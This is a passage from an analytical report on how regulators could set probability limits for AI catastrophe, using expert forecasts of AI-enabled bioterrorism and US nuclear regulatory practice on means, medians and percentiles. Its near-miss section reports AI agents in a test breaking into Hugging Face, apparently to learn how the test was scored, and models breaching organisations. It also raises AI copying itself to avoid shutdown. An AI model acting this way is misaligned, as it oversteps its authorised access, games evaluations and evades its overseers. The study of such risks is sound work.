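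*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a roughly similar result from historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI increased by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a virus like influenza. The reviewers' medians were similar, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

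The institute's next survey shows more clearly how widely answers can vary around a median. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how likely 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists thought a human-caused outbreak was in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A regulator who wanted to test the mean could not calculate it from these figures, because it could be anywhere from 0.33% to about 25%, depending on how high the top quarter of answers went.

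Parry and colleagues also provide some evidence that data can narrow the range. After the first round, the forecasters learned the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI models from mid-2025 completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. When 65 of the forecasters answered again, three months after the first round, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of the middle half of the answers was notably narrower. However, the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so some of the convergence may be due to conformity.

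| Study | Respondents | Harm and period | Median | Mean or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned experts | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | – |
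| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | – |
| Biological risk study, 2025 | 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% | – |
| Follow-up survey on biological risk | 77 forecasters | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 | 0.3% | Middle half 0.005% to 1% |

### What years without a catastrophe can prove

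Researchers can run trials of laboratory skills but not of catastrophes. The only direct data on the rate of catastrophes are the years in which none happened, and statisticians have a simple rule for such records. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in each year and the years are independent, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

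(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

Suppose ten developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. These 40 developer-years put an upper bound of about 7.5% a year on each developer's rate of catastrophe, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but 40 developer-years are too few to show it. Lowering the bound to 0.01% a year would take about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 calendar years for the ten developers.

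Switching to a more lenient statistic, such as the mean or median, does not bring the estimate under the limit. If analysts start by treating every possible annual rate as equally likely, then after 40 years without a catastrophe their estimate has a mean of about 2.5% and a median of about 1.7%. Both are more than 100 times a limit of 0.0001 (0.01%).

Counting something more frequent than years doesn't help either. If each developer's model held a billion conversations a year, the record would contain 40 billion conversations without a catastrophe, and the bound would be three in 40 billion per conversation. Multiplying that by a billion conversations a year gives the same bound of 7.5% per developer-year.

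Quiet years would also do little to settle the disagreement between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. At a constant rate, the concerned group's 20% by 2100 is about 0.29% a year, and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 0.0016% a year. The probability of 40 quiet years worldwide would be 89% at the concerned group's rate and 99.9% at the sceptics' rate, so such a record would be only weak evidence for the sceptics' estimate. The record would have to reach about 1,000 quiet years to be 20 times as likely at the sceptics' rate as at the concerned group's.

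### Why past years may not resemble future ones

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the 3/n rule assumes a constant rate. AI developers release new models every few months, and a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. Models also get more users and more access to other systems, attackers learn, and safeguards change.

Suppose a new capability multiplies the risk by five, as the median expert in the 2025 biological study expected for the virology test. If the 40 event-free years all came before that capability, they give an upper bound of 7.5% for the old rate and only 37.5% for the new one. The multiplier is itself an expert judgement, so analysts would still need experts to interpret the data.

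The developers' records may not be independent either. Companies use similar training methods and face the same attackers, so a weakness in one company's model may exist in all of them. In the extreme case, ten developers over four years provide only four independent years of data. The 3/n rule is inaccurate for so few years. The exact bound is 53%.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards the uncertainty about AI risk as mainly epistemic, as Touzet and colleagues do. Its example is a six-sided die with a star on one side and three more sides that might have one. The evidence supports a one in six chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six. CSET suggests reporting both kinds of figure, and calls the first belief and the second plausibility. Enough rolls would show how many stars the die has. But a new AI model is more like a new die,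 so data from earlier models help only if the models are similar.

### Near misses

Engineers who study rare accidents rely on more common events. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recount, the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a nuclear disaster from smaller failures that engineers could observe. A near miss is an event in which some of the steps towards a disaster happened but the rest did not. It can enter the calculation like this:

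yearly rate of catastrophe = yearly rate of near misses × probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

AI developers began to report such events in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

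Incidents like these can help analysts estimate the rate of near misses. If investigators counted four independent incidents in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate would run from about one to ten, which is much narrower than the range of expert opinion on biological risk. Incidents also provide evidence about particular safeguards. For example, OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July, and an analyst could use that delay to estimate how quickly a developer would notice a more dangerous escape.

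Near misses help much less with estimating the probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. If none of the four became a catastrophe, the exact 95% upper bound on that probability is again 53%. To meet a limit of 0.0001 per year with four near misses a year, the probability would have to be below one in 40,000. By the 3/n rule, the developers would need 120,000 harmless near misses to show this. At four a year, that would take 30,000 years, as long as it would take without near-miss data.

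Analysts can avoid this wait only by dividing the path from near miss to catastrophe into steps that are common enough to measure. They know most of the steps for a reactor, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this is not true of frontier AI. METR found that the agents at Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody knows how often agents with a more harmful aim would get as far, or what would stop them afterwards. A breach of a company's computers is also almost no evidence about the chance that a terrorist uses a model to make a virus.

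The count of incidents may be misleading. Companies find and disclose some incidents but not others, so the count can rise because they are looking harder. An analyst also needs to know how many tests or hours of use produced the incidents, and how the conditions differed from ordinary use. Developers tighten their safeguards after an incident, so last year's rate may no longer apply.

Near misses might still change some minds. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but expected to respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were with a sceptic who puts the risk by 2100 at 1% and would raise it to 3.4% if a particular warning sign appeared, or lower it to 0.4% if it did not. The 2026 break-ins do not meet the condition in the METR question, which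 required AI to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even if they raised that sceptic's estimate to 3.4%, the concerned group's median of 20% would still be about six times as high.

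## Why does the US nuclear regulator compare the mean with its safety goals?

Nuclear regulators also had to set limits on accidents that had hardly ever happened. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to write safety goals for how much risk a power plant may add to its neighbours' lives. Analysts could estimate that risk only within wide ranges, so in question 3d of its 1983 discussion paper on the goals, NUREG-0880, the NRC asked whether to judge compliance by the mean or the median and how much confidence to require.

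The Commission chose the mean in its 1986 policy statement, reasoning that analysts customarily use means when they weigh costs against benefits and that the mean is the correct figure for comparing risks of death. It added that using the mean does not remove the need to understand the uncertainties.

The second reason is the form of the goals, which *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains for the NRC. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death Americans generally face. Cancer deaths from the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths from all other causes in the area. In the 1980s accidents killed about five in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first objective came to about one in two million a year. The five in 10,000 is an average, and the matching figure for a reactor is its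 expected number of deaths, which is a mean. The median could be close to zero even for a plant that would kill many people on average.

Calculating deaths requires modeling the weather, the evacuation and the radiation doses as well as the reactor. For most decisions the NRC therefore uses two simpler measures. Core damage frequency is the rate of accidents that severely damage the reactor's fuel, and the NRC aims for fewer than one per 10,000 reactor-years. Large early release frequency is the rate of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect the people nearby, and the NRC aims for fewer than one per 100,000 reactor-years.

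The core damage figure is stricter than the health objectives require. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998) reprints a 1996 letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews the NRC's work. According to the committee, the health objectives alone could permit a core damage frequency above one in 1,000, but it wanted to keep the stricter figure. A plant whose true frequency is several times its estimated mean might therefore still meet the health objectives. Koessler and colleagues' margin of safety for AI would similarly build caution into the limit.

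### The alternatives in 1997

In 1997 NRC staff were drafting a guide for plant owners who wanted to change something their licence covers, such as by testing pumps less often. Owners would have to show that the change added little risk. In *Acceptance Guidelines and Consensus Standards for Use in Risk-Informed Regulation*, Callan (1997) presented the commissioners with three ways to compare an uncertain core damage frequency with a guideline.

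The draft guide used the mean, which was simple and suited a decision maker who is not averse to risk. Callan worried that people would treat the guideline as a strict limit, when the staff meant to tolerate a small excess if the owner had sound reasons.

Another option was to ask how much of the distribution lies below the guideline. Callan found this appealing but saw two difficulties. Somebody would have to decide how much confidence is enough, and although 95% is a common choice, nobody had shown it to be better than any other. The high percentiles also depend on the shapes of the input distributions, which analysts choose arbitrarily, usually paying attention only to the middle 90%.

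Callan illustrated the problem with two distributions, which can stand for two plants:

| | Lower value, per year | Higher value, per year | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 0.000053 (95% chance) | 0.001 (5% chance) | 0.0001 |
| Plant B | 0.000075 (80% chance) | 0.0002 (20% chance) | 0.0001 |

Both plants have a mean equal to the guideline of one in 10,000. A rule requiring 95% confidence would pass plant A, because exactly 95% of its distribution lies below the guideline, and fail plant B. Yet plant A might be at ten times the guideline, while plant B can be at most at twice the guideline. Callan argued that a regulator cannot choose between them without deciding how bad it is to exceed the guideline by a little or by a lot.

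The last option combined the two tests by requiring the mean to meet the guideline and the 95th percentile to stay below a higher one, such as one in 1,000. The NRC office in charge of nuclear materials and waste already used something similar. Adopting this option would have meant a new policy, and Callan noted that it still ignored the shape of the distribution.

The NRC staff kept the mean because the Commission had set the safety goals with means in mind. Other NRC rules use 95% levels, and the agency has used medians for earthquakes, so the mean is the convention for the safety goals but not for everything the NRC regulates.

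### How the guide uses the mean

The draft became Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998, and the NRC revised it for the third time in 2018. The owner calculates the plant's mean core damage frequency and the mean increase that the change would cause. The NRC will normally consider an increase below one in a million per reactor-year even if the owner has not calculated the plant's total. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must also show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC does not normally allow a larger increase. The figures for large early releases are ten times lower.

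The rule for very small increases came from an idea in Callan's paper: design uncertainty out of the decision. If a change does not affect the parts of the plant that the risk model omits, the owner need not study those parts to show that the change is harmless.

The NRC shades the boundaries between these regions in the guide's charts, with darker shading closer to the limits. The shading indicates that the boundaries are approximate and that reviewers will look harder at an application the closer it comes to them, so an increase of 0.0000099 gets much the same scrutiny as one of 0.0000101.

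Calculating risk from the mean value of each input can understate the mean risk. Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same make to fail, and the mean estimate for each is one failure in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the means gives one in a million. But if the valves share one unknown failure rate, a high rate for one means a high rate for both. For a lognormal estimate, the mean of the product is then exp(σ²) times the product of the means. This factor is about seven when the error factor is 10, so the correct figure is about seven in a million. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, owners should carry the uncertainty through the whole calculation unless they can show that this effect is unimportant. An AI developer would need to make the same correction if it relied on two monitoring systems built from the same model.

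### Why the number does not decide alone

The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed", whereas a risk-based regulator would decide from the calculated risk alone. Siu and colleagues explain that the NRC also considers compliance with existing regulations, safety margins, monitoring after a change, and defence in depth. Defence in depth means layering protections so that several must fail before a disaster occurs. These protections include the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor vessel, the containment building and the evacuation plan. The Commission's 1995 policy on risk assessment (Federal Register, 1995) treats risk calculations as an extension of traditional engineering regulation, not as a separate technology.

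The goals are not binding. In the transcript of the NRC's *478th Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2000), Joseph Murphy of the agency's staff describes them as something to aim for, with no penalty for falling short. The NRC can impose new requirements on a plant whose risk is above the goals, but normally only where the benefits justify the cost. Once the risk is below them, the NRC stops looking for ways to make the plant safer. Committee member Graham Wallis found this a strange idea of a goal, since a player tries to score, not stop at the goal line. The chairman, Dana Powers, replied that without a stopping point, a regulator would keep demanding improvements at tremendous cost.

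The NRC's power to shut down a plant rests on another standard, "adequate protection", which the Commission had declined to define as a number. Murphy argued that risk alone could not define it. A plant with an excellent core damage frequency of one in a million might expel the NRC's resident inspectors, and the agency would order it to let them back in or shut down. Thomas Kress, another member, described a plant that passes every inspection but has a core damage frequency of five in 1,000, which is 50 times the NRC's objective. He wanted a figure like that to count when the agency judges whether protection is adequate. Murphy agreed that a number would eventually become part of the definition, but thought the Commission was right to want more experience first.

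The NRC had already shown that it did not treat the goals as strict limits. In a 1997 memorandum that Callan also reprints, its chairman, Shirley Jackson, listed an argument against raising the status of the core damage objective, which was that several operating plants did not meet it by their own assessments. Those plants kept running, whereas a law that forbade any AI model with a mean catastrophe risk above one in 10,000 would adopt the NRC's statistic without the discretion the NRC has in applying it.

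### The mean as the probability of an accident

The theoretical case for the mean starts from a single decision. Suppose a regulator must decide whether a reactor may run for one year. There is a 40% chance that its accident rate is one in 1,000 per year and a 60% chance that it is one in 100,000. The probability of an accident in that year is

0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0004,

or about one in 2,500. In general,

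P(accident) = Σ P(rate = r) × r,

and the right-hand side is the definition of the mean. The sum treats ignorance about the rate and chance in the event alike, because the regulator faces both at once. The median rate is one in 100,000. An insurer who covered a large number of such plants and set its premiums by the median would collect about one-fortieth of what it paid out.

The mean rate exactly equals the probability of an accident only over a single period. Suppose a yearly rate is equally likely to be zero or 2%, so that the mean is 1%. The chance of an accident in the next year is exactly 1%. Over 50 years, a steady 1% rate would give a 39% chance of at least one accident, but the actual chance is 32%, because there is a 50% chance that the rate is zero. The mean still gives the right expected number of accidents, one-half. But for a catastrophe that can happen only once, compounding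 the mean over decades overstates the probability. It also ignores that each year without an accident is evidence for the lower rate and so reduces the mean.

The mean also doesn't show whether accidents would come singly or in clusters. If 100 reactors shared plant A's design and ran for 40 years, the expected number of core damage accidents would be 0.4, the same as if they shared plant B's. With plant A's design, however, there would be a 5% chance that the true rate implied about four accidents, while the worst case for plant B's design implies fewer than one. A regulator who especially fears a series of accidents therefore has a reason to prefer plant B, which is what Callan meant by a risk-averse decision maker. The problem is more serious for AI, where the same trained model may run in millions of copies.

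Finally, the argument depends on realistic inputs. If analysts enter deliberately pessimistic figures, the mean of the results can no longer be interpreted as a probability. Siu and colleagues describe NRC policy as requiring risk assessments to be as realistic as practicable, without pessimistic adjustments to compensate for uncertainty.

### When the model itself is wrong

The calculation above gave a probability to every rate the reactor might have. But Callan told the commissioners that the distribution in a real risk assessment expresses analysts' beliefs "conditional on the underlying model being correct", so its mean is the probability of an accident only if the model is right.

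After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Siu and colleagues report, critics objected that reactor models gave accident rates far lower than a simple count of accidents worldwide suggested, and that no assessment had predicted what happened at Fukushima. By then commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, and five had melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, more than three times the NRC's objective. Siu and colleagues answer that such a count treats all reactors as alike, whereas their designs and operation differ and many have become safer. They add that a risk assessment is a statement of current knowledge, not a prediction. This is a fair defence of a model for a particular plant, but it doesn't show how often such models are wrong.

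Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with that question in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, they argue, the result is really the probability given that the argument is sound. The argument may fail because the theory is wrong, because the model leaves something out or because somebody made a mistake in the arithmetic. If A means that the argument is sound, then

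P(disaster) = P(disaster given A) × P(A) + P(disaster given not A) × P(not A).

Their test case was the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. Scientists have made errors of this kind in important calculations. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about six megatons. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

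Suppose a developer's risk model gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe, there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1%. Then

P(catastrophe) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The possibility that the model is wrong accounts for 99% of the total. The following table varies each of the three inputs in turn.

| Model's result | Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Mean | 95th percentile |
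|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

Lowering the model's risk estimate by a factor of 1,000 hardly changes the mean, but a tenfold reduction in the chance that the model is wrong cuts the mean by about 90%. The 95th percentile equals the model's estimate because the chance of error is below 5%.

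### What this does to a strict AI limit

The stricter the limit, the more the mean depends on the chance that the risk model is wrong. Stuart Russell has mentioned a limit of one in 100 million for human extinction. A developer whose risk would be 1% if its model were wrong could meet that limit only if the chance of an error were below one in a million. No test of an AI system could support that much confidence in an argument about it. With a limit of one in 10,000, the chance of an error would have to be below 1%, but even 1% would be optimistic for AI. For example, a risk model built on the virology forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological study would have been wrong almost from the start.

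Developers could object that the result of such a test depends more on the regulator's assumptions than on their product, because the 1% chance of error and the 1% risk that follows from it are guesses, and changing either by a factor of ten can reverse the verdict. Callan saw the same difficulty with reactors. If each plant owner could choose its own alternative models and decide how much weight to give them, the results would differ from analyst to analyst, and the NRC could not make consistent decisions. He asked whether a standards body or the NRC should make those choices instead.

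But the doubt reflects a real risk. If 10,000 developers each relied on a model with a 1% chance of being wrong and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, about 100 of the models would be wrong and one catastrophe would be likely, even if every developer had calculated a risk of one in a million. Leaving the doubt out of the calculation is also a guess, because it assumes that the model cannot be wrong, which nobody believes. The objection is a good reason for the regulator to set both probabilities for everyone, since a developer that chose its own could pass by claiming great confidence in its model.

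Including the chance that the analysis is wrong also changes what developers would work on. Refining the main calculation no longer helps them, but a second analysis that rests on different assumptions does. If each analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong and the two fail independently, both are wrong only once in 10,000 cases, and the mean in the example falls to about two in a million. If the second would also be wrong in one out of ten cases where the first is wrong, the mean falls only to about one in 90,000. Developers can also add safeguards that would still work if their model were wrong, which lowers the probability of catastrophe in that case. Defence in depth does this for reactors. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening inside the reactor, but the containment building still held nearly all of the radioactive material.

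The safeguards committee's 1996 letter recommended using means in general, but warned that they might not be appropriate when the distribution is very broad, which typically happens when the model is uncertain. In those cases, the committee wanted the NRC to investigate why the uncertainty is so large, and perhaps commission research, but it did not let the uncertainty alone decide the outcome. Engineers can build a rig to test a disputed pump seal, but nobody has an equivalent for loss of control over an AI system. A regulator who followed the committee's advice would send most frontier models for further study, and would still have to decide whether developers could keep running them in the meantime.

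## Should the median replace the mean when experts disagree by orders of magnitude?

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.0001 on the yearly probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, and five experts estimate that probability as 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.1. The median is 0.0001, equal to the limit. The mean is about 0.02, or 200 times the limit, and 99% of it comes from the last expert. The mean of the other four estimates is about 0.0003.

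The NRC's case for the mean assumes that someone has assigned a probability to each possible value of the risk. Averaging the five answers treats each expert as having a one in five chance of being right, but nobody has checked whether the last expert deserves that weight, so one careless answer could decide the outcome.

The median avoids this, but it ignores large differences even when they matter. If the two most worried experts both raised their answers to 50%, the median would still be 0.0001. A regulator who tested the median could then approve a model that two of its five advisers gave a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Whoever appoints the majority of the panel can also control the median.

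### Combining the answers

Forecasters often use a compromise, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). An analyst multiplies the odds from all n experts, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The geometric mean works better on odds than on probabilities because it then treats an event and its opposite alike. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 99% chance of landing heads and another gives it 1%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, which don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 50% for each.

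| Method | All five experts | Without the highest answer | If the lowest answer were one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Median | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.0001 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00016 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |

A single very low answer can distort the geometric mean of odds, just as a single very high one distorts the mean. If one expert answers zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so a developer allowed to nominate even one panel member could exploit this.

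Geometric averaging makes sense if the experts are like instruments measuring the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But the pooled figure is still uncertain. In the example, the scatter of the five answers implies a standard error of about a factor of seven. A lognormal distribution of that width with a median of 0.00016 has a mean of about 0.001, ten times the limit. Even that mean is probably too low, because it assumes the experts' errors are independent, and AI experts read many of the same papers.

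Roger Cooke's method weights experts by performance. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for questions whose answers the analysts already know. The analysts check whether the true answers fall inside the experts' ranges as often as they should. They also check how narrow the ranges are, since a very wide range will almost always contain the answer. Experts who score poorly lose their influence. For AI, the test questions would have to be about events that have already happened or will happen soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on such questions did not correlate with views on long-term risk.

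### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Strong earthquakes are rare east of the Rocky Mountains, and geologists usually can't link them to known faults, so estimates of the hazard rely heavily on expert judgement. In the 1980s the NRC had Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory collect such estimates for nuclear sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power companies fund, collected its own. The medians from the two studies were fairly close, but at some sites the means differed by about a factor of ten. Much of Livermore's high mean came from one of its five ground-motion specialists, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than the others'.

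The NRC's staff accepted both studies, according to the draft guide in *Office Concurrence on Final Rule* (Meyer, 1996). The final version, Regulatory Guide 1.165, came out in 1997 and used medians, which made an applicant's choice of study matter less. For each of 29 existing sites, the NRC found the median estimate of the yearly chance that shaking would exceed the plant's design level. The middle value of the 29 was one in 100,000. A new plant had to withstand the level of shaking that, by the median estimate for its own site, had that same yearly chance of being exceeded.

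This limit was based on plants the NRC had already licensed, and it depended on the hazard models of the time. The NRC's *Issue 199* reports that preliminary results from 2004 raised the figure for the 29 sites to six or seven in 100,000, mainly because of new models of ground motion. If the NRC had updated its limit to match, it would have allowed new plants more risk because the old ones had turned out to be less safe than thought. An AI limit based on the median risk of models already on the market would have the same flaw.

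Regulatory Guide 1.208, the NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), offered an alternative that uses means. It sets a target for damage instead of shaking: the mean yearly probability that important structures begin to deform permanently should be one in 100,000. Engineers start with the shaking that has a mean yearly probability of one in 10,000 and multiply it by a design factor,

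DF = max(1, 0.6 × A^0.8),

where A is the shaking with a mean probability of one in 100,000 divided by the shaking with a mean probability of one in 10,000. If the rarer shaking is three times as strong, the plant must withstand about 1.4 times the starting level. The factor makes the chance of damage roughly equal at sites where the hazard falls off quickly and sites where it falls off slowly.

The NRC's stated aim in this guide was to make plants perform consistently. The mean suits that aim because engineers have to combine two uncertain quantities, the chance of each level of shaking and the chance that a structure fails at that level. If errors in the two are independent, the mean chance of damage can be calculated directly from their means. Medians do not combine this way, though the NRC gives no argument against the median in the guide. Applicants should also report the 5th, 16th,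 50th, 84th and 95th percentiles, so reviewers can see how widely the estimates vary.

The two guides also show why nobody can compare limits without knowing which statistic each one uses. A median of one in 100,000 looks ten times as strict as a mean of one in 10,000, but if the estimate is lognormal with an error factor of about 34, both correspond to the same level of shaking.

Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor, two engineers at the construction company Bechtel and a consultant, criticise the mean-based target for being insensitive to uncertainty, which they say discourages owners from investigating their sites. The mean does respond to uncertainty, since a wider distribution with the same median has a higher mean. But an owner cannot expect further study to lower the mean, because the median may change too, and if analysts are honest, their mean today already equals the average of the means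 that study might produce. An owner whose plant passes therefore has nothing to gain from further study and might end up failing. An AI developer just under a limit on the mean would have the same reason not to run more tests, so the regulator would have to specify which tests are compulsory.

### Making the experts argue

The gap between Livermore and EPRI led the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI to sponsor the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee had concluded that the biggest pitfalls in these studies were procedural rather than technical. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), sets out a procedure for using experts.

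SSHAC separates two jobs that Livermore's experts had combined. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator weighs all the models and tries to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold if they had studied the same evidence. The evaluators put the models on a logic tree, in which each branch is a possible answer to a disputed question and carries a weight. Multiplying the weights along a complete path gives the weight of one hazard estimate, and the weighted estimates from all the paths form the distribution.

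The procedure has four levels. In a Level 1 study, a small team reviews the published work and assigns the weights. At Level 2 the team also contacts the researchers behind the models, and at Level 3 it brings them together in workshops to defend their models. At Level 4 each evaluator on a panel produces a distribution, and a facilitator combines them. Reviewers check that the team has considered the full range of views.

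A SSHAC panel would require the expert who said 0.1 to explain the reasoning behind that figure to the others, rather than simply average the five answers on AI. The figure might rest on a misunderstanding, or the expert might have noticed a danger that the others missed. But even after this discussion, the mean would still be sensitive to a serious minority view. As with a small chance that a risk model is wrong, a 1% weight on the argument for 0.1 would by itself put the mean at ten times the limit.

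AI also changes faster than geology. The NRC has since published a stricter framework for deciding when to update old seismic studies, some of which have been used for decades. By contrast, forecasters' estimates of biological risk from AI went out of date within months.

### The dispute over percentiles

In a 2005 exchange in *Earthquake Spectra* about which statistic engineers should use, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer opposed the mean. They argued that the weights on a logic tree are judgements about the relative merit of models, not true probabilities, so the average they produce has no clear meaning. They also objected that, for very rare shaking, a few branches with low weights can supply most of the hazard and push the mean above the 85th percentile. (In the AI example, the mean is higher than four of the five answers.) They preferred that engineers openly choose a percentile,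 according to how confident they want to be that the true hazard is no worse.

Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell (who had been on the SSHAC committee) and Gabriel Toro replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, and Roger Musson in *Against Fractiles* (fractiles are percentiles). They argued that the weights express how strongly the analysts believe in each model, so the mean is the overall probability of the shaking, given what the analysts know.

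Abrahamson and Bommer are right that analysts often choose weights loosely, but percentiles depend on the same weights. If a weight of 5% does not mean a 5% chance, then the 95th percentile does not provide 95% confidence, and the hazard does not have a 50% chance of exceeding the median. This is a better reason to distrust every summary statistic from a poor study than to prefer one of them. Their stronger point is that when the mean lies above the 85th percentile, compliance depends on how the analysts weighted a few extreme models, which is the part of the study they understand least. McGuire and colleagues could reply that the risk itself depends on those models, and that a regulator who dislikes this should study them instead of choosing a statistic that hides them.

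### Yucca Mountain

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered switching to the median for Yucca Mountain, a proposed underground store for nuclear waste in Nevada. Its rule, 40 CFR Part 197, originally limited a nearby resident's radiation dose to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court struck down the cut-off because Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found no scientific basis for it.

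In 2005 the EPA proposed a second limit, 350 millirem a year, for the period from 10,000 to a million years. It would have compared this limit with the median of the simulated doses while keeping the mean for the first 10,000 years. The EPA argued that a few extreme simulations could dominate the mean over such long periods and that the median would better represent the central result. Critics objected that this would weaken the standard. In its final rule of 2008, the EPA lowered the limit to 100 millirem a year and adopted the mean for both periods, citing the Academy's recommendation to compare mean values with the standard.

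The change of statistic could have mattered almost as much as the change of limit. If the mean dose were three times the median, the proposed limit of 350 on the median would equal a limit of 1,050 on the mean. The final rule would then be about ten times as strict as the proposal, although the published number fell only by a factor of 3.5.

The EPA's proposal would also have applied the more lenient statistic to the period the agency knew least about. A regulator would do the same by testing the mean for cyberattacks, where there are records of incidents, and the median for loss of control over AI.

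### "Dissolving AI Risk"

A similar argument about AI began in 2022, when the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered prizes for essays that changed its view of AI risk. The fund put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI was invented. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry by a health economist who posts online as Froolow, estimated 1.6% by accounting for uncertainty.

Froolow used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model, which divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, such as whether AI would be hard to align with human intentions and whether a misbehaving system could disempower humanity. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Froolow surveyed 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. Multiplying the typical answers for the six steps gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

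A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. A single low answer makes the product small, and a high answer cannot make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% does not raise that. The geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 results was 1.6%, which became the headline estimate.

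The mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%. One reader pointed out that Froolow need not have run the simulation to find it, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. When Froolow multiplied the six average answers, the result was 9.74%, and missing answers probably explain the small difference. So parameter uncertainty, which the simulation was supposed to bring in, did not lower the mean at all. The fall from about 9.7% to 1.6% came entirely from the change of statistic. (The 18.7% was higher because Froolow had used the geometric mean of odds for each step, which gives great influence to answers close to 100%.)

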